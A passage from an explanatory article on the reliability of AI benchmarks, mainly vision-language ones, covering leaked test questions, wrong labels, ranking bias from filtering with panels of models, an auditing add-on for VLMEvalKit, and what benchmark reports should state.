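Public questions may also be in the models' training data. Testing a model without the images catches some memorised answers, but the model may need the image to recall others, and those questions then appear to test vision.

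Leaked questions are hard to remove completely, and those that remain distort scores more when the leak is larger. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) tested a common detection method on a model that had deliberately been trained on questions from MMLU, a text-only exam benchmark. The method missed about 14% of the leaked questions when it was set to discard 10% of the clean ones. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 questions have leaked, and that a model answers all of these correctly but only 60% of the others. With those error rates, 112 leaked and 180 clean questions would remain after filtering, and the model would score about 75% on them. If only 200 questions had leaked, it would score about 61%, close to its true level of 60%.

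New questions that the team keeps private avoid this problem, at least until they leak, but they are no more likely to have correct labels. When Piercy and colleagues had people relabel LVBench, a long-video benchmark released in 2024, the relabeling corrected 20.5% of the gold labels. They also changed the content of the question, answer or wrong options in over 30% of the items. Repairing items this way preserves a benchmark's coverage better than deleting them, but people have to examine every item.

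### How do the filter's models affect the result?

When models filter a benchmark, their strengths and weaknesses determine which questions count as easy, hard or defective. If a filter removes every question that its panel of models can solve, a panel that is good at charts will tend to remove more chart questions than a panel that is good at photographs.

| Questions | Number | A answers correctly | B answers correctly |
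|---|---|---|---|
| Easy charts | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Easy photographs | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Hard questions | 40 | 18 | 16 |
| Full pool | 100 | 72 (72%) | 70 (70%) |
| Left by the chart panel | 70 | 42 (60%) | 46 (66%) |
| Left by the photograph panel | 70 | 48 (69%) | 40 (57%) |

System A scores higher than system B on the full pool and after the photograph panel's filter, but B scores higher after the chart panel's filter, because that panel removed the questions that A was better at. A system does worst when the models used for filtering are strong in the same areas.

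Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a filter model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided that the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a question stays only if fewer than two of four models solve it. A model's vote affects whether a question stays only when exactly one of the other three has solved it. The question is then removed if the model gets it right and kept if the model gets it wrong, and neither outcome can raise the model's score.

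Li measured this penalty using saved results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. A model that voted lost 4.1 points on a panel of eight and 0.4 points on a panel of 96. When four of the eight voters came from one family, the family's non-voting models also lost about 0.7 points compared with similar models from other families.

The team behind MMLU-Pro, a harder edition of MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight belonged to the Llama 2 family. Li ranked 154 systems on all the MMLU questions and again on those that remained. In 36 pairs, the order reversed in a way chance could not easily explain, and the system that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama 2. People also removed some questions after the filter, so the choice of models may not explain the whole effect.

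These results come from text and code, but the proof does not depend on the kind of question. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already found this problem after filtering four language datasets with 18 different models. No model rose in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, and most fell several places. Stronger filter models also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended more on doubtful labels.

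MMGist reduces the risk by using 12 filter models from five companies. But the five models that judged whether questions were defective are also among the 27 that MMGist ranks. A model that answers a sound question incorrectly may also wrongly label it defective, which is a good reason to have people confirm the labels, as Yuan and colleagues did.

The ranking of two models reversed after DatBench cleaned the datasets in its general category. On the original datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-3B beat the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 78.6% to 70.3%. On the cleaned set, the larger model led by 62.1% to 59.8%. The reversal may be a correction, since one would expect the larger model to be better. But cleaning also changed the mix of questions, and the published totals don't show whether the correction or the new mix mattered more.

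### Old scores and future progress

Scores from before and after cleaning are not comparable. GPT-5 averaged 70.0% on the original pool and 49.8% on MMGist. Yuan and colleagues suggest repeating the filtering as models improve, and Joshi and colleagues want to recompute their subset periodically. After each update, new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones.

If a team only deletes questions from a benchmark, it can use saved answers to recalculate every old model's score. That doesn't work if the team rewrites questions or removes the answer options, because the old models never answered the new versions.

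Filtering can also leave too little room to measure progress if it drops every question that today's models fail. Joshi and colleagues therefore reserve up to 20% of each DatBench subset for questions that all 27 models failed but the judge model rated as sound.

The reserve is a sensible safeguard, but it will not stay useful for long, because larger models can already solve many of its questions. In MMMU-Pro, 435 questions passed the judge's review after all 27 models had failed them. If Claude Fable 5.1 missed 162 of the benchmark's questions, as its score suggests, it gave the labelled answer to at least 273 of the 435. The reserve also excludes any sound question that the judge misunderstood, and those may stay difficult the longest.

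### Auditing every time a model runs

A third option is to leave the benchmark as it is and check it continually. In October 2026, Degtiarev and colleagues released an add-on to VLMEvalKit that does this with the answers the toolkit already saves. The only extra computing is a blind run for each model. A single command then performs six checks:

| What the add-on examines | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
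| Accuracy with and without the image | Questions on which the image makes no difference |
| The models' most common answer and the gold label | Possible wrong labels |
| How far the models agree on an option | Possibly ambiguous questions |
| Which models answer correctly | Questions that are too easy, too hard or poor at separating models |
| How often each option letter is correct | A letter that rewards guessing |
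| How similar the options are | Near-duplicate options |

The output is a list of suspicious questions for people to review. The main results on MMStar were 134 possible label errors and a small excess of questions on which the image made no difference.

The results depend heavily on which models are included and how the categories are defined. When gpt-5-nano was left out, the share of MMStar questions on which the image made no difference was 34.4%, up from 20.2%. The share of questions that clearly need the image was 22.5% under a strict definition and 54.8% under a looser one. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore advise reporting any such figure with its margin of error, the level expected by chance and its range across groups of models.

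The add-on failed on the yes/no questions of HallusionBench, which labels 591 questions as dependent on the image and 360 as answerable without it. Degtiarev and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the image improved the models' accuracy, which should have put the image-dependent questions higher. But a random image-dependent question ranked above a random question from the other group only 49% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The check for wrong labels did not work because it looks for option letters, which yes/no questions lack. Nobody has yet shown that the add-on works on multiple-choice benchmarks other than MMStar.

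Routine checks could also catch scoring faults, which cleaning the questions does not fix. In DatBench's results, all four Qwen2.5 models scored below 1% on locating objects in an image, while Qwen3-VL-2B scored 76%, most likely because the older models write coordinates in a format the scoring program does not handle.

### What should a benchmark report state?

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and interviews. Fourteen had no repeated runs and no reported statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5 out of 15, though developers widely reported results on it. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed 672 programming benchmarks, found that practice lagged behind awareness of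 the problems, and offered a 55-point checklist for such benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues describe their checklist as a minimum. All criteria count equally, so a team could raise its score with easy improvements such as better code comments, and the checklist can't establish whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Combined with the evidence on vision-language benchmarks, it suggests that a report should state:

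- what the benchmark tests, which images and languages it covers, and how people should not use the score;
- the version, with a list of every question that the team has changed or removed;
- the scoring rule, the judge model if there is one, and the share of each model's answers that the program could not read;
- the scores of random guessing, of people and of models without the image;
- the margin of error, and how much the score varies between runs;
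- how many labels people checked, whether they chose those items at random, and how many they found wrong or ambiguous;
- if models filtered the questions, which models they were, what rule they followed and whether any of them or their relatives appear in the ranking, as Li recommends;
- which questions are public, when the team released them, and what it has done to keep them out of training data;
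- where users can report errors, and whether anyone still maintains the benchmark.
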